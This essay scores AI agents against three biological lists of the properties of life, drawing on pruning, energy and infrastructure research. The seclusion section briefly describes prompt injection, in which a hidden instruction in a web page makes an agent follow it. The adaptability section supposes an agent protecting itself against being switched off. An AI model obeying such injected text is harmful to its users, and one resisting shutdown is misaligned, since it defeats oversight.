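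The self-recognition tests were based on the mirror test for animals, in which researchers mark an animal's forehead and see whether it notices the mark in its reflection. In the first test, Alavi and colleagues briefly trained two networks on different sets of 5,000 digits and recorded the numbers that each produced in a middle layer. A separate module then classified pairs of these recordings as "self" (both from the same network) or mixed (one from each), and it was right every time.

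But each self pair was the same set of numbers twice, so the module only had to check whether the two sets matched. The module also did the recognising, rather than either of the networks. When the researchers replaced half of one network's numbers with the other's, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. They took this as evidence of deeper cues, though the half that still matched could also explain the result.

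In the second test, Perplexity, Claude, ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Copilot each answered the same ten questions. Each chatbot then ranked the five sets of answers by how likely they were to be its own. The accuracy the paper reports depends on where a chatbot ranked its own set, not on its share of correct answers. Claude, Gemini and Copilot ranked their own sets first and got 100%. Perplexity ranked its own fourth and got 25%. ChatGPT-4 got 50%, which presumably means it ranked its own second.

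Each chatbot took the test only once. If all five had guessed at random, there would have been about a 6% chance that three or more were right. In their answers, Gemini also stated that Google had created it, and Copilot gave its own name and Microsoft's. Unless the researchers removed those lines before the ranking, both chatbots could have succeeded just by reading them. Perplexity could not reproduce most of the answers when the researchers asked it to confirm that the document had uploaded, so it may not have had all of them to compare.

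The chatbot test measures, at most, whether a model can pick out text like its own. Alavi and colleagues accept that this is not evidence of subjective self-awareness and that a model may just be matching word patterns. They present their framework as an invitation to further research and do not claim that any current system is conscious.

### Where a score goes wrong

An analogy is too loose if it lets an ordinary laptop meet the criterion. By the standards that Alavi and colleagues apply to AI, a laptop has all seven pillars. Its operating system is a program, and its keyboard software improvises by learning the owner's vocabulary. The laptop also keeps applications apart, has a processor and memory, quarantines infected files, slows down when it overheats and requires a password.

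Alavi and colleagues considered whether their criteria would let in simple machines. They excluded cars because a car does not continually modify itself as conditions change and cannot preserve itself against wear without human help. They argued that advanced AI can retrain itself without close human direction, but in their own experiment people corrupted the images, designed the defence and ran the training. They therefore applied the criteria more strictly to cars than to AI.

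Farmer and Belin's scoring does better here, because a laptop cannot make another laptop and so fails on reproduction. Their scoring is weaker on metabolism, because any running program directs a computer's use of electricity, so a spreadsheet would get the same credit as a computer virus.

A score can also go wrong by combining properties that belong to different things. Farmer and Belin mostly avoid this with evolution by stating that it is a property of the lineage. Crediting the virus with its host's metabolism is more doubtful. Spafford made the clearest error when he counted growth as present because the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. That is growth in a population, which can happen without any individual getting bigger.

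The problem is worse for the Life* Score. The architecture belongs to the model, the processors belong to a data centre, and engineers usually do the retraining. The experiments also tested self-maintenance in one set of digit classifiers and self-recognition in other digit classifiers and in chatbots, so adding the two results together would not give the score of any actual system.

Overlapping measures can also cause double counting in indexes such as those that rank countries. *Chapter 6 Weights*, which discusses an index with 27 indicators, warns that combining correlated ones can have this effect. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises considering whether to adjust the weights for such correlations.

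Living things tend to have many of the properties of life together, so correlation between items on a list of these properties is not a fault by itself. A rabbit's metabolism and its ability to respond are closely connected, but they are two separate facts about the rabbit. Double counting means counting the same fact under two items.

On Farmer and Belin's list, a computer virus gets three points largely for being code that copies itself. The code is a pattern, it reproduces, and it is the stored representation from which the copies are made. If we merged these three items into one, the virus would score 5 out of 6 (0.83) instead of 7 out of 8 (0.88). The overlap makes little difference here because the virus does well on most of the other items.

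Alavi and colleagues rely more heavily on counting one feature toward more than one pillar. Some form of learning or retraining accounts for improvisation, regeneration and adaptability, so a system that stopped learning could lose three of the seven pillars at once. They also use sandboxing as an example of both compartmentalisation and seclusion.

### The rules for scoring AI agents

The main unit is still one running agent. Items that apply only to a population get a lineage score, labelled as such. This keeps Mayr's historical items in the scoring without treating a single agent as though it had evolved.

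Each item scores 1 if the unit meets it, 0.5 if the unit partly meets it, and 0 if the unit does not. The 0.5 score is the least precise because it covers everything from barely meeting an item to almost fully meeting it.

Each item also gets two readings. On the strict reading, a system meets an item only if the system itself does what the list's author describes. On the functional reading, it meets the item if something in or around it plays the same role, whatever that thing is made of and whoever supplies it. A computer virus would score 0 for metabolism on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one, which is roughly why Spafford disagreed with Farmer and Belin.

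The functional reading is deliberately generous, so a laptop would get some of the same points. It allows electricity from a data centre to count towards an agent's energy, because the agent runs on it, but it doesn't treat the evolution of the agent's lineage as the agent's own.

All items on a list have equal weight. *Chapter 6 Weights* notes that this is tempting when we know too little about how the measures are related, but that it assumes they are equally important. That assumption is doubtful for life, and different weights could change which of two systems scores higher. Equal weights at least stop the scorer from choosing weights that produce a preferred answer.

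Each list has its own total, out of 8 for Mayr, 8 for Farmer and Belin, and 7 for Koshland. A single total out of 23 would count a stored program and evolution three times each.

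## Program, organisation and response to surroundings

Eleven of the 23 items concern the plan that directs a living thing, how its parts fit together, and how it responds to its surroundings. Many of them overlap, so one fact about AI agents often settles two or three scores. Each score is for one running agent, such as Voorhees's dot, Puck, but most of the experiments are on models rather than whole agents. Researchers can damage a model whose weights are public and see what happens, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that to a dot.

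### What counts as an agent's program

Koshland's program is the plan of a system's ingredients and their interactions. Several parts of an AI agent could count as its program: the weights, the code that defines the model's computation, the harness code, and the written instructions given to the model.

A gene specifies a protein, which then carries out a function. A model's weights are themselves working parts, because the computer multiplies the input by them when it runs the model. In this respect the weights are more like the connections in a brain than like genes.

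Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, distinguished genetic programs from somatic ones, which the body builds as it develops. When a male turkey displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system controls his movements. His genes guided the development of that program but do not control the display directly. An agent's weights are like the turkey's somatic program, and the code and data that produced them are more like his genes.

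In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) describes experiments in which small language models wrote out code that trained the next generation. He similarly compares the code to a genome and the training to development, because the code contained a way to learn the new model's weights but not the weights themselves.

A rabbit has genes in almost every cell and uses them all its life to make proteins. Puck contains the code that defines each model's layers and the harness code that determines what happens after each step, but the code that trained its models stays with OpenAI. The code Puck contains is an organised plan for how its software parts interact, but it does not describe the chips that run them. Puck therefore scores 0.5 for Koshland's program on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one.

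One could give an agent a full point on both readings, because Koshland allowed for other mechanisms and an agent's ingredients are arguably its software. But biologists borrowed the word "program" from computing, so a computer program would be expected to pass, and even a pocket calculator does.

Farmer and Belin's requirement of a stored self-representation is slightly different. They and Hintze both discuss the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce. In Hintze's account, such a machine needs a description of itself. Like DNA, the description serves both as instructions for building the offspring and as something to copy into it.

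So does a file of weights, in a sense, because a computer can load it to run the model and can also copy it. But the agent does neither. Hintze points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. An agent with access to the file could copy it, but OpenAI does not publish its weights, and a dot presumably has no access to them. No single file describes the whole dot either, since its memory and harness are separate from the weights and it switches between models.

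This item also scores 0.5 on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. The strict score is lower because the software that copies and loads a dot's weights belongs to the company, whereas the cells that read a rabbit's DNA are parts of the rabbit. The case for a higher strict score is that Farmer and Belin gave computer viruses credit just for storing their own code, and that the rabbit itself can't read its DNA.

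Mayr's version of the program also has to direct the organism towards goals, so its score depends on whether agents have goals at all.

### A pattern whose parts depend on one another

Farmer and Belin's first property, that life is a pattern and not a particular material object, is the easiest for an agent to meet. Puck can move to different servers and use different weights and still be Puck. Puck scores 1 on both readings. The main objection is that the property is too easy to meet, because a song is also a pattern that survives a change of material.

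Hintze reports another objection, from a 2023 paper by De Collibus, that a language model can be switched off and restarted without being either alive or dead. That is true, but we can also freeze and revive some organisms, and we don't conclude that they were never alive.

Researchers have tested interdependence by removing some of a model's parts and measuring what it can still do. This is the nearest equivalent to breaking Farmer and Belin's rock or organism in two.

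Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, did this with neurons, the small units in a model that each output one number. They studied 21 models, the largest with 72 billion weights and more than 1.1 billion neurons. First they added noise to the input and ranked the neurons by how much their outputs changed. Then they masked neurons (set their outputs to zero), starting at the top of the ranking, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.

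In Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights, masking three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to about 22,000 and reduced the model's scores to zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The effect was smaller in some other models. Reaching the threshold in Qwen2.5-32B required masking 45 neurons, and perplexity rose only to about 100. Masking neurons at random in three of the largest models raised perplexity gradually, and the increase was still modest after 1,000 neurons.

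The critical neurons also appeared to compensate for one another. Llama-3.2-1B has four of them and a normal perplexity of about 18. Masking any three left perplexity below 25, but masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found something similar with larger parts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The researchers counted 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1. Removing ten specific experts cut the model's average score on five difficult tests from 75.64 to 1.81. After random removals, the average was 75.53.

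These models therefore behave more like organisms than like rocks. So does the whole agent, because the harness has nothing to run without a model, and the model stops after one answer if there is no harness. Interdependence scores 1 on both readings.

This item requires the parts to depend on one another, and a model's parts do. But a car also has interdependent parts, so meeting this item proves little by itself. The damage to a model is also reversible. Farmer and Belin connected interdependence with the ability to die, but Qin and colleagues could restore a model completely by no longer masking the neurons, whereas an organism that has died cannot be restored by putting the missing part back.

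### How much damage a model can take

Farmer and Belin also list stability under small changes, and the random removals suggest that models have some of it. Research on compression provides more evidence, because engineers often delete parts of a model or store its weights less precisely to run it on a smaller computer.

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping those that contributed most on a sample of mostly code. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the original model solved 89.0% and the reduced model 89.6%, a difference easily explained by chance. On a second set of 378 problems, the score fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. The damage was much worse outside coding, with perplexity on general conversation rising from 5.2 to 12.0. With only a quarter of the experts left, the model solved 78.7% of the first set and 65.9%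 of the second.

Jha also removed a large share of the experts at random, and the models collapsed. Su and colleagues' random removals did almost no harm, but they removed only a few experts at a time, which is less likely to remove a critical one. If a model has three critical experts in different layers, removing a random half of each layer spares all three only one time in eight.

*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a model that broke when its experts per layer were cut from 256 to 64. Its weights were also heavily compressed, to about 2 bits each, but tests showed that removing the experts caused the failure, not the compression.

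Whole layers vary in the same way. Attention layers relate different parts of a text to each other, while MLP layers process each position separately. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites results for the model Mistral, in which removing eight attention layers lowered average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697 and removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 0.534.

A language model's performance often declines suddenly as layers are removed. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that several models stayed robust while researchers removed redundant layers, then collapsed when the removals reached the early and middle layers. Many organisms also tolerate damage only up to a point. A person can stay healthy after losing one kidney, but not after losing both.

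Compression tests may underestimate how stable an agent is. Jha found that storing a model's weights at 2 bits lowered its coding scores when it had only one attempt at each problem, but not when it could run its code, get the error messages and try once more. A harness gives an agent the same chance to correct its errors.

The harness is also the least stable part of an agent, because it is ordinary code, which small errors can break. In Hintze's experiments, the simplest self-copying model occasionally got characters wrong when reproducing its own program, and every one of these errors was fatal. One error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the surrounding system could not find it. Farmer and Belin worried that computer viruses were similarly fragile.

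The model and the code around it get one combined score, which is 0.5 on the strict reading because the model tolerates small changes and the code often does not. On the functional reading the score is 1, because engineers test the code and restart it when it fails. I keep the strict score below 1, even though some single mutations kill organisms too, because most do not, whereas nearly any change to a working line of code stops it from working.

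The same experiments are also relevant to Mayr's first item, complex and adaptive organisation at every level. A large model is complex, and the evidence suggests that it is organised as well as large. Its neurons, experts and layers have different roles, training has fitted them to one another, and the harness connects the model to memory and tools.

However, Mayr's item also covers the capacities that come with this complexity, including growth and replication. An agent responds and uses energy, but people build it, enlarge it and copy it. It scores 0.5 on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. The best argument against the half point is that growth and replication are separate properties, and that Mayr's item should cover only organisation. Scoring organisation alone would give an agent 1, but it would also give an airliner 1.

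### Differences in kind, and unpredictability

Mayr's claim that the important phenomena of life are mostly qualitative is hard to test, but one approach is to ask whether agents' abilities differ in kind or only in amount. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing one layer from a model could sharply reduce its scores in mathematics and coding while leaving its ability to summarise articles largely unchanged.

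Without certain layers near the middle, Llama-3.1-8B often failed to give the first part of the answer to sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6. Qwen-2.5-7B lost track of brackets in computer code when the researchers removed its layer 23. When they removed a quarter of Llama's layers and retrained it, the model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that required a written answer.

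Damage to a model affects some abilities more than others. For example, a damaged model may lose arithmetic but still be able to summarise. These abilities differ in kind, much as the courtship displays of two species do. The item scores 1 on both readings.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that quantities predict a good deal about language models. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes the scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's perplexity from its size and the amount of training data. Biology has few such laws, which was partly Mayr's point. But we can't tell from a perplexity formula whether a model will lose its ability to do arithmetic or handle brackets, and this item is vague enough that it should count for little either way.

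Unpredictability is easier to examine, because we know where much of it comes from. A language model's calculation ends with a score, z, for every possible next token, or small piece of text. Software turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers every token the model could produce. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how random the result is. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and above 99.99% at 0.1. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities.

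People can therefore turn this randomness down or off. Jha turned it off by always taking the most probable token. Repeated runs of the same model then gave identical results, and the model still solved 89% of the first set of programming problems.

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, by Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, proposes a test of whether a system's unpredictability is lifelike. Randomness does not count if people can remove it without affecting what the system does, because it then has no constructive role. Sampling seems to fail this test, at least for coding. It may do better in creative writing, where always choosing the most likely word could make the result duller.

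Karelin and colleagues are more interested in a second source of variation, which can persist when sampling is off. Computers round off numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Large models run on many processors in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. The network can then amplify a tiny difference until it changes a word, and everything after it may change too.

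They suggest this could help explain why language models are so capable. That is speculative, and Jha's identical runs count against it. Engineers can also force the additions into a fixed order, though this usually slows the calculation. As far as we know, the rounding errors are a side effect of running models quickly.

Mayr's point that nobody could deduce everything about an organism from its parts does not involve randomness. For a model with public weights, we have complete knowledge of the parts. In one sense we can deduce everything about the model from them, as no biologist can for a rabbit, because running the calculation gives the exact output.

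In another sense, models are unpredictable. Nobody could have read through the weights of Qwen2.5-72B and seen that it would fail without three particular neurons. Jha had to try two rules for choosing which experts to keep in Google's Gemma to find that the one that worked best in Qwen did 12.8 percentage points worse than its rival. Unpredictability scores 0.5 on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one, where randomness from the sampling software counts. The strict score could reasonably be 0 if an exact calculation counts as a prediction.

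### Responding, remembering and learning

The two items about response are Koshland's adaptability and Farmer and Belin's functional interactions. An agent can respond to experience in three ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts.

The most immediate way an AI agent responds to its surroundings is by adjusting within a task, much as a person pulls a hand out of a fire. An agent that runs its code, reads an error message and corrects the mistake has changed its behaviour without changing its weights or its stored memory. According to Nisioti and colleagues, a language model's internal state depends entirely on the text in its context window, the limited amount of input it can process at once. The adjustment is lost when the task ends and that text is gone.

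An agent can also write to a lasting memory. Nisioti and colleagues describe Reflexion, a method in which an agent evaluates its own attempts and stores the lessons for later. Dots now similarly store what they learn about their users. Koshland gave calluses on the feet of someone who walks long distances barefoot as an example of a lasting response in the body.

Mayr distinguished between closed and open programs. In a closed program, which is common in insects, the genes contain the complete instructions. An open program leaves room for information from experience. A gosling hatches ready to follow a parent but has to learn which animal that is. Similarly, a dot's weights and harness make it ready to learn a user's preferences, and its memory supplies the details.

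The third way is to change the weights, which is how a model learned most of what it knows. Nisioti and colleagues describe experimental agents that judge their own outputs and train on the best of them. In some studies, though, models got worse when they trained on text they had generated. Karelin and colleagues write that current language models usually cannot modify themselves, but mention exceptions, including a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues.

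For commercial agents such as dots, the company changes the weights, usually by switching to a new model. A dot may therefore become much better at mathematics overnight without having learned this from its own experience. Changes to the program fall under Koshland's improvisation, which belongs with evolution.

An agent can clearly respond to its surroundings, and in more varied ways than many animals. Farmer and Belin's item also includes anticipation, and the dot that prepared a forgotten invoice anticipated a need. They add that organisms create and control an internal environment, which a dot does to some extent when it organises files on its own virtual computer. Functional interactions score 1 on both readings. The main objection is that these interactions serve the user and not the dot, but Farmer and Belin did not say whom the function had to serve.

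Koshland described response more specifically, using examples such as hunger and pain, which help the organism survive. A dot's responses mostly serve its user's tasks. It may send a reminder when its user's bill is overdue, but it does nothing to prevent OpenAI from withdrawing the service.

One could reply that a dot helps itself to continue by serving its user, because OpenAI is more likely to keep running agents that people find useful. Similarly, a sheepdog herds sheep for the shepherd and gets fed. But a sheepdog also eats when it is hungry and runs away from danger, whether or not this helps the shepherd.

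An agent might also protect itself because it can't finish a task once it is switched off. Its survival would then serve the task, whereas Koshland's organisms find food in order to survive. Adaptability scores 0.5 on the strict reading, because the responses are fast and flexible but mostly not about survival. It scores 1 on the functional reading, because OpenAI's staff and systems respond to threats to the service on the dot's behalf.

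### Does an agent have goals of its own?

The remaining item is Mayr's evolved program, which makes an organism capable of goal-directed activity. Mayr defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program must be material and must exist before the process begins. The case that agents pursue goals is strong under this definition.

An agent meets these conditions. When a user asks Puck to plan a trip, a computer stores the request before Puck starts work. The weights and harness then guide Puck through many steps towards a finished plan, with corrections along the way. The conditions do not require consciousness. Mayr avoided words such as "purpose" and "intention" for plants and animals because he thought they raised irrelevant questions about psychology.

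In an early essay, excerpted on the email discussion list Darwin-L in 1993, he wrote that an individual's purposive action, so far as it depends on its genetic code, is no more or less purposive than that of a suitably programmed computer. In 1992 he wrote that the programs of information theorists and those of biologists are strictly equivalent, and that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition.

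In the same 1992 essay, Mayr called human artifacts "only analogs", although he had once suggested extending the word "teleonomic" to them. His example was loaded dice, which have no program, and he wrote in the next sentence that truly teleonomic activities depend on having one. An AI agent does have a program, so this passage may not exclude it. A more serious difficulty is that he described each program behind teleonomic behaviour as the result of natural selection.

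Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, argues that AI systems only mimic agency. Karelin and colleagues cite him for the view that models such as ChatGPT may simulate intelligence, and connect this with the criticism that such models lack the grounding needed for real meaning. Jaeger's main argument is that living things continually make and maintain themselves and can therefore have goals that come from within, whereas an algorithm's target is set by somebody else. He adds that organisms have no division like the one between software and hardware, and that they mostly face problems that are not defined in advance, while algorithms deal with well-defined ones.

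The last of these points looks weaker now than it did when chatbots only answered questions. A dot with no assigned task beyond "Find ways to help me" doesn't have a well-defined problem and has to decide what to do. Nisioti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models lie dormant until something calls them. This is still true of a model, but a harness can now call it repeatedly without a new request from the user. They also thought that most agents count as autonomous, in a permissive sense, once they have some control over how they act, but noted that many people consider self-sustaining digital agents out of reach.

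Jaeger's first point is harder to answer. One reply is that organisms did not choose their basic goals either. A migrating bird got its tendency to fly south from natural selection, just as Puck got its goals from training and a user's request. If a goal has to originate inside the individual to be its own, then the bird's goal is not its own either.

But the bird will probably starve if it stays in the north, so the goal matters to the bird, wherever the goal came from. Nothing comparable happens to Puck if the trip goes badly. Some critics go further and argue that a program can't have anything at stake if people can restart it from the same state without loss. Karelin and colleagues reply that large models no longer repeat themselves exactly, so each conversation is in a sense mortal. I don't think this reply works if it means only that a conversation can't be repeated, because a coin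 toss can't be repeated exactly either, and the coin has nothing at stake.

Puck has goals in the sense that a program directs its behaviour towards particular results. It has no goals of its own in Jaeger's sense, because it does not maintain itself and its success or failure makes little difference to whether it continues. Mayr's item requires goals only in the first sense, but it also requires an evolutionary history, which Puck's program lacks. Puck therefore scores 0.5 on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. Someone who considers natural selection essential to the item could give it 0, but Mayr has separate items for natural selection and common descent, so this would count the same absence three times.

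### Scores for the eleven items

An agent gets full marks for all eleven items on the functional reading. This reflects the leniency of the reading as much as the properties of agents, since a laptop would get most of the same points. The strict scores are more informative, and seven of the eleven are half points.

| Item | List | Strict | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Koshland | 0.5 | 1 |
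| Stored self-representation | Farmer and Belin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evolved program for goal-directed activity | Mayr | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pattern, not material | Farmer and Belin | 1 | 1 |
| Interdependent parts | Farmer and Belin | 1 | 1 |
| Stability under small changes | Farmer and Belin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Complex, adaptive organisation | Mayr | 0.5 | 1 |
| Qualitative phenomena | Mayr | 1 | 1 |
| Unpredictability | Mayr | 0.5 | 1 |
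| Adaptability | Koshland | 0.5 | 1 |
| Functional interactions | Farmer and Belin | 1 | 1 |

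## Energy, materials, boundaries and repair

An agent can move from one server to another, but it always needs a physical machine to run on. Six of the 23 items concern this physical side of life: energy, metabolism, special molecules, a container, the separation of processes, and repair. Current agents score much lower on these than on program and response.

### Where the electricity goes

In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues measured the power that a whole server drew while an agent worked on 50 software engineering tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights. The average task used about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours. The server drew 1,406 watts, so a task would have taken about 35 minutes. An adult's body runs on roughly 100 watts, so it would take more than eight hours to use the same amount of energy.

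The two GPUs that ran the model used 56% of the power. Ordinary processors used 24% and memory 1%. Most of the rest went to cooling fans and to losses in converting the current to the voltages the chips need. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was producing text and about 150 watts while the agent's tools were running, for example when it tested its code.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Inside a chip, current charges and discharges billions of tiny switches whose states represent the numbers in the calculation, and each change loses a little energy. Fans or water carry the heat away. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's data centres consumed 1.15 litres of water for every kilowatt-hour their computers used. When the task is over, the agent has produced text and changed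 files, but the chips contain the same silicon and metal as before.

A commercial agent may use less energy than the one in this experiment, which had a server to itself. Companies save energy by processing many users' requests together. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from 1 chat request per second to 16, the energy per token fell by more than two-thirds.

Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, including cooling and idle machines. An agent calls its model many times for each request. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls. He estimated that each prompt used about 150 watt-hours, with a range of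 60 to 290.

*TokWatt* (Bahi 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, uses Hausfather's figure for an agent task and notes that no provider has published measurements for agents. The energy a dot uses per task is therefore unknown, but it is probably hundreds of times what a chat answer uses.

### Why using energy is not metabolism

A bacterium that feeds on sugar breaks some of it down for energy and uses carbon from the rest to build its own proteins, membranes and DNA. In good conditions it can make enough new material to divide within an hour. An AI agent uses electricity only for energy. Factories made its chips before it started, and running it adds no material to them.

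Farmer and Belin require a metabolism that converts matter and energy from the environment "into the pattern and activities of the organism". Read strictly, this criterion gives an agent a score of 0. The agent converts no matter, and the computer converts the energy, as Spafford objected in the case of computer viruses. Electricity does support the agent's activities, and it slightly changes the agent's pattern, because a dot such as Puck saves new facts about its user.

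Koshland's energy pillar, a continuous supply of energy from outside, is easier to meet. A running agent stops as soon as its power is cut, whereas a file of weights can sit on an unplugged disk for years. Koshland did call life an "open and, in this case, metabolizing system", but "in this case" suggests he was describing life as we know it. The pillar does not require the energy to go into building anything, so even a boiling kettle meets it.

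Energy scores 0.5 on the strict reading and 1 on the functional one. The agent depends on a constant flow of energy, as Koshland requires, but it has no equivalent of a plant's leaves to take energy in. Puck relies on a data centre, which is part of its surroundings. One could argue for a full point because Koshland never said that an organism must obtain its own energy, and an unborn rabbit gets all its energy from its mother, but its own cells still process what she supplies.

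### Can an agent borrow a metabolism?

Computer viruses provide the best argument against scoring Puck's metabolism at 0. Farmer and Belin credited them with a metabolism borrowed from the host computer, whose energy they use to preserve their form, respond to the rest of the machine and alter its storage. Puck uses a computer's energy in all these ways too, so it seems unfair to deny it a borrowed metabolism when a virus of a few hundred lines is credited with one.

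A possible reply is that a virus causes its host to build more viruses. When a flu virus infects a cell, the cell's machinery reads the virus's genes and makes viral proteins and new copies of those genes, which assemble into new viruses. Nutrients that the cell took in become parts of the new viruses. When Puck uses a data centre, it usually produces something for somebody else, such as an invoice or a travel plan, rather than more of Puck.

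This reply separates Puck from a flu virus, but one problem is that building more viruses is reproduction, which has its own item on the list. A mule never produces another mule, but it has a metabolism, which builds new tissue as the mule grows and replaces old tissue. The reply works better if it only requires some of what a metabolism produces to go into the growth, upkeep or offspring of the thing that has it.

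The other problem is that an agent does use some of its computing on itself. In Hausfather's logs, 96% of the tokens processed were text the agent had already read, because the model rereads its whole context at every step. This rereading resembles upkeep, since the agent would lose track of what it was doing without it. But it only retrieves what the computer has already stored, and Hausfather assumed that it takes about a tenth as much energy per token as reading new text.

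Saved memories are a better example, since they last and make Puck a little different from any other dot. So the host does add to Puck, but only information, and very little compared with what Puck produces for its user. A computer virus is a stronger example because its host uses the borrowed energy to make whole new copies of it. The same would be true of an agent that copied itself.

A metabolism supplied by something else counts under the functional reading, so an agent scores 1. It still scores 0 under the strict reading, as would a flu virus. Farmer and Belin likewise describe viruses as having no metabolism of their own and using their host's.

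### No special molecules

Mayr's item on chemically unique large molecules is the simplest to score. An agent's strict score is 0 because neither the agent nor the chips it runs on contain DNA or proteins. Circuit boards contain plastics, which are large molecules, but so do ordinary nonliving objects such as buckets.

An agent scores 0 on this item under both readings. The functional reading is harder to apply, because it ignores what a thing is made of, and this item is only about that. One could argue that an agent's weights qualify because they store information, as DNA does, especially as Mayr thought that life's molecules did not differ in principle from smaller ones. But his item on the genetic program already includes storing information, so an agent would get two points for the same weights.

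### What a sandbox keeps in and out

Engineers usually confine an agent's tools to a sandbox. Luo and colleagues ran each task in a Docker container, which gives programs their own files and limits their access to the rest of the computer. A dot has a virtual machine for the same purpose.

Unlike a membrane, which protects what is inside it, a sandbox mainly protects everything outside it from the agent's mistakes. It also stops other programs from interfering with the agent's files. The sandbox encloses only part of the agent. Puck's tools run on its virtual machine, but the model runs on other servers and the company stores the memory separately. The company provides each of these boundaries, whereas a cell makes its own membrane.

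Koshland's main reason for requiring a container is that it keeps chemicals concentrated. This does not apply to files, because moving a file to a larger disk does not dilute its contents.

The closest equivalent to dilution in software happens in the model's context. A standard attention layer divides its attention among the tokens it can refer to, in shares that add up to 1. With *n* tokens, the average share is 1/*n*, which is 0.001 for a thousand tokens and 0.00001 for a hundred thousand. Adding irrelevant text could therefore leave less attention for the relevant text.

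A model can still give nearly all its attention to a few relevant tokens when its input contains a lot of irrelevant text, whereas molecules in a diluted cell meet less often. A sandbox wouldn't prevent this kind of dilution, because the irrelevant text is already in the agent's input. A harness can help by summarising old text or retrieving only what the agent needs, and Luo and colleagues suggest both methods as ways to save energy.

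AI agents score 0 for compartmentalisation on the strict reading and 0.5 on the functional one, because a sandbox gives some of a membrane's protection but has no concentrations to maintain. Koshland also said that a container preserves the arrangement of its contents, and he allowed for other mechanisms, so a functional score of 1 would be reasonable too.

Separate contexts contribute more to seclusion, Koshland's pillar that keeps processes inside the container from interfering with one another. An agent can divide a large job among subagents, each with its own context, and receive only their reports. This resembles Koshland's description, in which signals pass from one set of reactions to another only through specific channels.

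Within a single context, however, an agent has no reliable separation between the user's request and a web page it reads, because both enter the same input. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the page, the model may follow it, an attack called prompt injection. This is like an enzyme in a cell acting on the wrong molecule. Developers train models to resist such instructions, but the training sometimes fails.

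Seclusion scores 0.5 on the strict reading and 1 on the functional reading, which also counts the separation that the harness and operating system provide. A strict score of 0 would be defensible because engineers designed the separate contexts, but the score is 0.5 because the agent often decides when to use them.

### Who repairs the machines?

Hardware fails often when thousands of chips work together. The most detailed records come from training runs, which use the same kinds of chips as the data centres that run agents. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, which is common, the whole job stopped about nine times a day.

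Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The most frequent cause was GPU memory, with 155 cases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar rate for an earlier Meta model, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, on roughly half as many GPUs.

In this kind of training, one failed GPU stops all the others. Salpekar and colleagues calculated that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and could take 10 minutes to restart, so it would make progress only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups, so that if one group fails, the others can continue while it restarts.

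Software handles much of the recovery. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects faults, removes suspect machines, brings in spares that have already passed their checks and reloads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The system sometimes removes a whole group of machines without identifying the faulty one, because a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time in productive training.

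Some failures need no new hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large ByteDance jobs, in which restarting on the same machines solved 22.7% of failures. But *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that automatic restarts on a cluster of 504 GPUs succeeded in only 4 of 12 series of attempts. The median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when staff did the work.

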